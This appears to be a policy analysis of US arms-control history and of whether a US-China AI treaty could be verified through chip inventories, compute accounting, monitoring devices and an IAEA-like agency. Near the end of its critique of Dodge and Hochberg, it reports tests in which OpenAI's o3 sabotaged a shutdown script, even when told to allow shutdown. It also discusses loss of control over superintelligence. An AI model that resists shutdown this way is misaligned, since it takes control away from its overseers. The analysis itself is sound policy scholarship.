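| Result of an arms race (rival, host) | 50, 40 | 53, 37 | 60, 30 |
| What the host risks by cheating | 2.8 | 6 | 6 |
| What the host expects to gain | 4 | 4.6 | 6 |
| R + E | Not needed | 97 | 104 |
| Is there a deal? | No; cheating pays | Yes | No; one side would walk out |

In the middle column, the host stays honest because cheating would gain it 0.2 × (80 − 37) − 4 = 4.6 but risk (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 10 = 6. If it expelled the inspectors, it could expect 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 − 4 = 44. The rival could get 53 by breaking the deal, so a division of 100 can match what each country could get, since 53 + 44 = 97. In the last column the rival could get 60, which brings the total to 104, more than there is to divide.

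Weaker inspections would not make the deal in the last column work if secrets leak in proportion to the detection gained. To keep R + E within 100, the leak could be worth at most 6, which would limit the chance of detection to 34 percent. The host would then risk 4.72 to gain 5.2, so it would cheat.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the host was arming, even if the weapon could be built quickly and used decisively. With perfect inspection, the rival would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. This result assumes that each country is a single decision-maker, which describes the United States poorly. The CIA, the Senate and the state of Texas have all had their own views on what the country should accept.

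### Iraqi palaces, British stockpiles and Soviet missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms competitions that together account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the first, the United States was the rival demanding access. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons, but they were also his homes, and the Iraqi security office that concealed the programs also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

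Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. An air force could draft trained mechanics from civilian life, and factories could switch from commercial to military aircraft. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as the Allies' successful supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had shown, but Britain did not want inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level," which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that inspections would show the promise to be worthless.

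The INF Treaty is the main case in which the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets eased. Coe and Vaynman credit more limited inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than real military secrets. This account oversimplifies the American position, since Coe and Vaynman date Washington's interest in limited inspections to 1986, but American negotiators were still formally demanding access to any site in March 1987.

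Coe and Vaynman's theory fits American behavior well, since the United States never let inspectors in without some way of protecting its secrets. But they judge how severe the trade-off between inspection and secrecy was largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could have cited secrecy instead.

Neutral inspectors can ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a country is complying. The United States relied on such inspectors for chemical plants and civilian reactors, though the Iraqi case shows why a host country might not trust them. Better satellites help by reducing the need for inspectors. Open societies should also find it easier to make deals with one another, because outsiders already know more about them.

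### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Later research on dual-use technology, covering 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms, explains why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. Outsiders need less access to catch a cheater when they can easily tell a weapon from similar civilian technology. Inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty if armies and industries use the underlying technology widely.

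Warships are easy to recognize, but ships have many uses, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s relied on spies. Civilian and military nuclear work are harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. Inspectors therefore need close access, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces, which helps explain why so many governments accepted intrusive safeguards. Chemical weapons had a narrow role in armies, but the chemicals used to make them have many civilian uses, and chemical companies pressed for protection of their trade secrets.

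Successful agreements have almost never covered weapons that are hard to recognize and rely on widely used technology. The ban on biological weapons is an exception, but it has no inspection system. Washington and Moscow failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and considered inspections of their own satellites too revealing.

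Coe and Vaynman emphasize better satellites in explaining why the 1964 missile freeze failed and the 1972 limits succeeded. This research gives a different reason, that Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. The two shared boosters and launch sites in the early 1960s, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different. Both changes happened over the same few years, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

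Governments can sometimes make a weapon easier to spot by also restricting civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have exposed any tank but clearly harmed their economies.

### Upheaval as an opening

The secrecy problem changes slowly, so it does not explain very well why an agreement comes in one year and not another. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval helps explain the timing. A new leader or serious unrest makes foreign governments less sure that their old judgment of a country still holds.

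If Washington is 90 percent sure that a rival would cheat, it has little reason to negotiate. If upheaval in the rival country lowers that estimate to 50 percent, a treaty may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive inspections. Friendly governments expect each other to comply, so they may have relied on an informal understanding until new doubts lead them to write it down and exchange some information. Both kinds of agreement are possible even if no one believes that the new leader is better than the old one.

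Vaynman links agreements between adversaries to leadership changes and unrest, and uses the INF Treaty as the main example. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote that the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in Congress had put Reagan in a serious position. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In the dissertation behind the book, Vaynman (2014) also tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes.

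The INF example is less clear than the statistics. Gorbachev offered serious concessions on inspection, so the Americans may have responded to good news about him and not just to uncertainty. Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, while governments change much more often, so upheaval at most creates an opportunity for agreement. American elections can also end that opportunity, as they did for the INF and Open Skies treaties after 2016.

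### Scoring 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements. The work was done at a two-day research event, using arms control data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The paper scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of ways to check compliance, how far inspectors could go, whether the inspectors were independent, whether inspections were automatic, whether the agreement provided for satellites and other remote sensors, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covered.

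START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. Open Skies scored 36.47, the ban on biological weapons 18.82 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.35. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the top scores better than the weapons' risk does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

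Symmetry was not one of the six features scored, so this conclusion is an interpretation of the ranking. The Iran deal counts against it, since Iran accepted the inspections and the United States did not. But the conclusion fits the broader history of nuclear limits. The Quincy Institute points out that these limits mostly bound the two largest arsenals, while China usually stayed out.

The scores also depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose. The number of checks and the depth of access count most, at 2.0 each, while automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life count 1.5 each. An online tool lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts. A difference of five points between START I and the INF Treaty therefore means very little. The Antarctic Treaty's low score looks odd, because the treaty lets observers into any station at any time. A score that rewards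 many kinds of checks tends to favor long, complicated treaties.

### Are the commitments just shallow?

None of these theories matters much if the United States accepts only limits it would have observed anyway. Downs and colleagues thought this was true of most American arms agreements since 1945. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze American missile launchers at the existing number. The second, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues accepted that the INF Treaty and START I required more change, but were not sure how much, because that depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties, and the Soviet Union was about to disappear. The same doubt applies to the United States, which would probably have cut its forces too as the threat faded.

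The Washington Naval Treaty made deeper cuts than most arms treaties, but some countries violated it. Japan's violations were the worst, but the United States also converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers that displaced close to 36,000 tons, when the limit for converted ships was 33,000. The American record on the treaty is still good, because the United States scrapped the ships it had promised to scrap.

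Political scientists later debated the same problem using an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the conditions that lead governments to sign explain much of their later compliance. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and still change what they do afterward. They also criticized von Stein's statistical method and found that selection explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's earlier ones.

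The reply's logical point is clearly right, but it shows only that treaties might constrain states, and measuring how much they do is harder. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that reached conflicting results.

In the US case, the best answer to the sceptics is that some burdens grew or became clear only after the country joined. In 1994 the Senate did not know which US laws WTO panels would rule against, yet the United States later changed many of them.

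Downs and colleagues also explain why even a deep agreement may have weak penalties. Leaders want penalties severe enough to stop constant cheating but mild enough that they can still cheat when an important industry demands it. George W. Bush's steel tariffs are an example.

### Restraint as a bargain with weaker states

John Ikenberry's theory tries to explain why the United States accepted the WTO when it had no serious rival, which Coe and Vaynman's theory does not. Ikenberry argues that when one country comes out of a major conflict far stronger than the others, they know it could dominate or abandon them. By accepting rules that restrain its power, it gives them a reason to cooperate instead of resisting. It gives up some immediate gains but gets an order that may still favor it after its lead has shrunk. Democracies should be better at making such commitments because their promises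 are more credible.

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, written in the late 1990s, Ikenberry used the idea to explain why America's alliances outlasted the Soviet Union. Many realists had expected the alliances to weaken without a common enemy, but he argued that these realists had underestimated how far institutions bind their members.

Lyndon Johnson's offer of nuclear inspections also fits the theory, because Japan and West Germany would not accept a burden that the United States refused entirely. But the theory explains less about treaties with Moscow, because Washington was not trying to reassure Moscow as a junior partner. It also fits recent events poorly. An American president can leave most treaties on a few months' notice, and the United States disabled WTO appeals without leaving the organization. Weaker countries would be unwise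 to rely on American self-restraint if it lasts only while Washington likes the order it built.

### The conditions compared

| Arrangement | Reciprocal? | Mutual vulnerability? | American secrets protected? | Little given up? | Could others hit back? | Who at home had to act? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Yes | No | No inspectors | Partly | Yes | Senate, Navy | Mostly kept; expired |
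| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Unequal timing | No | Only at first | No | Not soon | Probably Senate | Never adopted |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No inspectors | Partly | Yes, at first | Senate, Pentagon | Kept, then left |
| Nuclear safeguards, 1980 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Senate, companies | Kept |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Senate, Pentagon, a company | Left after Russian breach |
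| START I and New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Senate, Pentagon | Limits kept; expired |
| Open Skies | Yes | With Russia | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Senate, Pentagon | Left |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Somewhat | Congress, Army, companies | Carried out late |
| WTO rulings | Yes | No | No inspectors | No | Yes, until 2019 | President or Congress | Mostly obeyed, then blocked |
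| Iran claims tribunal | Yes | No | No inspectors | No | Yes, in foreign courts | Executive branch | Paid |
| World Court on Mexican prisoners | Yes | No | No inspectors | Yes | No | States or Congress | Texas refused |

Several entries in the table are judgment calls. Because most of the cases are agreements that the United States joined, the table is better evidence of which conditions were unnecessary than of which were sufficient.

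Protection for secrets is the most consistent condition. The United States had such protection in every case where it admitted inspectors, with the least under Open Skies. It withdrew its own proposals when the protection looked too weak.

Reciprocity is almost as common, with the nuclear safeguards as the main exception. But reciprocity is not enough. Americans arrested in Mexico have the same consular rights as Mexicans arrested in Texas, and this did not persuade Texas to hold the reviews that the International Court of Justice had ordered.

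Mutual vulnerability was present only in the treaties with Moscow, so it is not a general requirement for accepting limits and inspection. It may still be necessary for the most intrusive military inspections, because the United States has let a rival's officers inspect its missile bases only when that rival could destroy the country.

Many of the agreements were easier to accept because they asked little of the United States. But it sometimes complied even when doing so was a real burden, as with the WTO and the Iran tribunal. In both, the other side had a remedy if Washington refused. Mexico had none, and it did not get the reviews it sought in Texas, even though they would have been a small burden. Paying Iran was also easier because, unlike the Texas reviews and some of the WTO cases, it required neither a state's cooperation nor a new law.

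Some conditions disappeared after the United States joined. Russia became too weak to punish the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the blockade of WTO appeals removed the threat of authorized retaliation. In both cases American restraint ended, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

Open Skies is an exception to this pattern. Russia could still close its airspace in return, and the flights revealed no more than before, but the United States left anyway. The conditions in the table mostly concern the burdens of an agreement and the consequences of breaking it, rather than its benefits. By 2020 the administration no longer thought the flights were worth much to the United States, and it gave little weight to their value for allies.

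## Whether the United States and China have reason to limit AI

The United States would have reason to accept a treaty limiting AI only if the treaty gave it something it could not get by staying ahead of China. That depends mostly on how long the American lead is likely to last and on whether American leaders have more to fear from China's AI or from their own.

### The American lead in late 2026

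The best public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the best American models. Leading developers also have stronger models they have not released, so the gap between public models is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

The American lead in chips is probably longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced AI chip China could buy under license was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia product. Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's export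 controls, but *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also describes China as behind in both models and hardware. Chinese state media and commentators, however, say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead, according to Asia Times.

The United States is therefore slightly ahead in existing models and further ahead in its capacity to build new ones. A ceiling on the power of new models would keep it from using that extra capacity, much as the naval treaty of 1922 kept it from using its extra capacity to build warships. China's burden would come from inspection, because its government is more secretive and inspectors would probably learn more there that outsiders do not already know.

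The US government has shown that it will restrict its own AI companies for security reasons. Dodge and Hochberg write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its latest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. Anthropic has since released newer versions. A treaty might have to limit what companies can develop, which the department did not do.

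### Dangers the two countries share

The United States signed its most intrusive arms treaties with a rival that could destroy it. AI has not made the United States and China newly vulnerable to each other in that way. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the superpowers agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means.

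Some dangers would threaten both countries no matter whose model caused them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, or could lead a government to misread a nuclear warning or believe it had a brief chance to strike first. They are less worried about terrorists building a nuclear bomb, because the materials and precision manufacturing are still hard to get.

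The United States and China most clearly share an interest in preventing a man-made pandemic, since neither government would gain from one started by a terrorist group. But preventing one calls for fairly narrow rules, such as requiring safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests. China might find even these rules harder to accept, because users can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Diplomats have made little progress on such subjects. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft final document.

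### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI about as capable as a person. Others want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They assume for the sake of argument that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They say that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

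A decisive advantage from AI would have to include the power to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would then have a reason to attack American data centers and chip plants before the AI system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways such an attack might be avoided, none of them attractive. The rivals might not realize what the system could do, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but that is unlikely given the chips, electricity and researchers it would need. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that either side could lose it by slowing down for safety.

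Even without a war, the winner of an AI race might lose control of its own system. An overwhelming advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the United States won and kept control of its system, the few people running it would have as much power over other Americans as over China.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with the American one first:

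| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If q is the chance that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which means q > 1/9. An 11 percent chance of Chinese restraint would be enough, so inspections could be far from perfect.

This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which makes winning only slightly better than a race by both countries. If Washington valued winning alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would limit AI too. At 10 or above, no degree of certainty would be enough. People who want to race generally believe that winning would be worth a great deal, so they will accept the argument only if they accept how dangerous winning would be.

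Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument also does not apply to the more common American position. Most politicians who talk about beating China want a general technological lead, not a crash program to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses look alike. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, since developing it should require the largest data centers and no economy depends on it yet. But the most capable models today are commercial products, and an attempt to build superintelligence might look much like a company's work on its next model.

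### Sabotage and theft

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way to get restraint without a treaty. Each country could attack the other's most important AI facilities, so neither would dare to bid for dominance. Hatz explains that they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage creates a weaker mutual vulnerability than nuclear weapons do. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt about what has happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI system, so the saboteur needs to know how close the rival is. An attack that comes too late is useless, and one that comes too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

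A rival that has fallen behind could also close much of the gap cheaply by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. According to Hatz, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and he expects spying to keep rival AI teams close behind too. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up with an American project if it can spy on it, and has more reason to attack the project if it can't.

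If sabotage is a real possibility, both governments have some reason to tell each other what they are building, because an attack based on a mistake would hurt them both.

### Fear of a rival and fear of one's own system

If the United States fears only China, it will want to develop AI faster, and it will accept a limit only if it can check that China is keeping it too. Fear of losing control of an American system would give it a reason to slow down regardless of what China does.

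In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. So would evidence that the chance of losing control was above 20 percent, even without an agreement. The United States would still want an agreement in that case, because a Chinese system that escaped control could do just as much harm to Americans.

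Fear of losing control of AI also makes cheating less attractive, since a government that cheats runs the risk itself. But this helps only if leaders take the danger seriously, and each government may believe its own engineers are more careful than the other's.

### The case against limits

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg published two versions of their article through the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains most of their argument that nobody can inspect AI, but the argument deserves an answer regardless of who wrote it.

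They argue that AI is a general capability and that it is a mistake to treat it as a weapon to count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no change in the model. Shaw and colleagues agree that this makes treaty limits difficult. The objection is strong against a ban on military AI, but weaker against a limit on building the most powerful models, because building them takes chips, electricity and large buildings.

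Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling the same things, because they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, cloud access and skilled people. They also describe serious gaps in the existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organizations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If Washington cannot track the chips, its policy of denial will fail too. If it can, a treaty could use some of the same methods, though it would also have to cover chips that China makes itself.

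Dodge and Hochberg also argue that limits favor the side that is behind, and that China wants them for this reason. This is true of a ceiling that neither country has reached, because the country behind can catch up while the leader waits. A freeze on the number of advanced chips would instead preserve the American advantage. In September 2026 Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). That fits Dodge and Hochberg's theory, but Xi might have said the same if he were sincerely worried about AI.

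Their third claim is that China would cheat while American law forced the United States to comply. They point to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet violations of arms treaties, and China's conduct under trade agreements. Distrust is a good reason to demand inspections, but it does not rule out every treaty. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union in 1987 either, and its inspectors still watched the Soviets destroy their missiles. According to American intelligence agencies, Russia began secret work on a banned missile after the inspections had ended.

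The United States sometimes complies less reliably than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, as Mexico found in Texas and China found at the WTO. But they are right that it has a much better record on arms treaties than Moscow, and that catching a cheater achieves little if nobody responds.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West will control the key inputs for five to ten years, and for ten only with better enforcement. By their own account the lead is temporary, which is normally a reason to bargain while it lasts. They would probably reply that China would never bargain honestly.

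Their policy also does nothing about the danger that American developers might lose control of their own systems. They cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of AI, but keeping such a model from China would not make it safer in the United States.

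### Why a confident leader would refuse even warnings

An agreement to warn each other asks much less than a limit does, but a leader who expects a lasting monopoly might refuse that too. Suppose each government promises to tell the other when it reaches a dangerous new capability. Let p be the chance that the United States gets there first, W the cost of giving a warning and B the benefit of receiving one. The deal is worth making for the United States if

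(1 − p)B > pW.

The benefit of receiving a warning has to be more than 1.5 times the harm from giving one if p is 0.6, and more than 19 times if p is 0.95. A government certain of always being first would give warnings and never receive any. Its rival might also learn from each warning when to steal or sabotage a system.

Warnings about accidents are easier to accept because they reveal less, and because even a confident leader might need China's help if an American system spread to Chinese computers.

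American confidence in its lead would probably fall if Chinese developers kept matching American models within months, if China began making competitive chips, or if someone stole the weights of a leading American model. Ordinary use of the models may already be reducing that lead. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. A serious loss of control at an American company might change more minds than any of these, because it would make being first look less valuable.

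However, if AI sped up American research so much that America's lead over China grew every month, American leaders might decide that they could win outright. They would then have the least interest in an agreement at the same time that China had the most reason to consider sabotage.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

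After the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for handling incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same two agreements in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. It uses the term for all AI, so the name does not show that the two sides discussed superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

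The results of the November summit in Shenzhen are vaguer. Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but he did not define it. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

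These are at most political commitments. They do not limit how powerful either country's AI may become, and they give nobody a right to inspect. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

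## Whether AI limits could be checked without exposing secrets

Trump and Xi's understandings on AI give neither government a right to inspect anything, so the evidence on AI inspection comes from proposals. Under a simple one from Daley, the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computing and let monitors watch it. An undeclared run above that threshold would be a violation. The agreement would not limit how capable a model could become, but monitors would need much the same access to check compliance as they would to check a cap on capability.

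### From chip inventory to inspection

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. Several governments and companies have treated 10²⁶ operations as the point where extra scrutiny should begin. If one chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, a run of that size takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

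A developer with 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

The two governments would first have to find out who has the chips. Under Daley's plan, each country's law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large data centers to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive the inventory. Its inspectors could count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that none left.

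The count would miss any chips that never entered the inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the most advanced chips, while several scattered sites may be able to train one model together. But even a seller's count can be doubted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed, a customer at the center of an inquiry into chips diverted to China.

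Before a large run, the developer would declare where it would take place, how many chips it would use and how long it would last. The other government would have to learn at least that the run was coming, because warning is the purpose of the agreement. During the run, devices in or beside the chips would report how much computing the chips had done, ideally without revealing the code or data.

The secretariat would also need to know that nobody was using the remaining chips for an undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it resembles the stock records that nuclear plants keep for the IAEA:

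unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours.

If a country has a million advanced chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes only 0.8 percent of their time in a year, so monitors would have to account for more than 99 percent of that time to rule one out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that robust auditing of companies' computing logs could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That is accurate enough for the paper's own plan, which in its example would cut research on more capable AI from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. But 6 percent of the million chips' time is enough for seven runs of that size.

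If the records were inconsistent, the secretariat could ask for managed access to a particular site. The table adds some details that Daley does not specify.

| Step | Who supplies the information | Who would see what | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | Chip makers, data center operators | Secretariat sees the number and location of chips | How fast a country could expand its computing, and which buildings to sabotage |
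| Declaration | Developer | Both governments learn of the run; secretariat sees its size and dates | When a new model is due |
| Monitoring the run | Chips or attached devices | Secretariat sees the computing used so far | Training methods, if the records are too detailed |
| Accounting for other chips | Cloud companies and other operators | Secretariat sees evidence of permitted work | Customers, breakdowns, government projects |
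| Managed access | Site owner, with government escorts | Inspectors see the machines and logs that bear on one question | Layout and security of the site |

### Inspectors as a substitute for unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, a chip could prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers could fake its location. Inspectors could start counting chips in person before engineers solve that problem.

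The same applies to checking what the chips are doing. Monitors could rerun parts of a declared job to see whether they get the same result, but this requires a data center that both governments trust with the developer's code. A simpler method is to limit the cables so that chips within a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the wiring but would not need to see any code.

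The weakness of this approach is that it requires more of the access governments are least willing to give. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, but in 1987 the United States lost its enthusiasm for inspections at any site once it considered what Soviet officers might see. Counting chips and checking cables resembles measuring trucks at the gate in Utah, which Washington accepted, though there is no close precedent for letting a foreign inspector read a company's training code.

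### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which they call layers:

- Security features inside AI chips could keep records of what the chips did.
- Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
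- Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing took place.
- Whistleblower programs could protect and reward staff who report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations on their own.

Several imperfect layers can be strong together. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one of the six would expose it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. For the last three alone, it is 78 percent. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the people in a secret project are loyal and can keep quiet, so the figure for those three is probably lower. They may also work better in the United States than in China, where staff would have more to fear from the state.

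Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, and governments already spy on one another. The other three layers are much less ready. Some AI chips already have features that protect data during processing, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. That period has now passed, and in August 2026 Daley still considered it conjecture that monitoring could show compliance without exposing secrets when the adversary is a state.

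*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why checking AI limits may be harder than the nuclear record suggests. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell two similar missiles apart by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides could check the result. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. This is a serious problem for a treaty on what models can do, but less so for Daley's example, because chips and electricity are easy to measure.

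### An agency like the IAEA

The inspectors could work for an International AI Agency, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to harmonize and monitor national regulation. The agency would grow out of cooperation among governments' AI safety institutes, begin by evaluating models, and later try out audits and inspections of data centers. Under a companion agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

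Belfield also describes a check that reveals only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with something else cannot answer in time. This could help confirm that supposedly idle chips are idle, but it cannot distinguish a forbidden run from ordinary work for customers.

The agency would have an easier task than the IAEA in one respect. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. The bargain is less promising. Access to chips might persuade countries that need to import them, but the United States already has the chips, and its policy is to deny China the best ones. Under the nuclear system, the United States could also choose which of its plants were eligible for inspection. An AI agency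 that allowed the same choice would miss many of the companies it was supposed to watch.

### How doubts and demands feed one another

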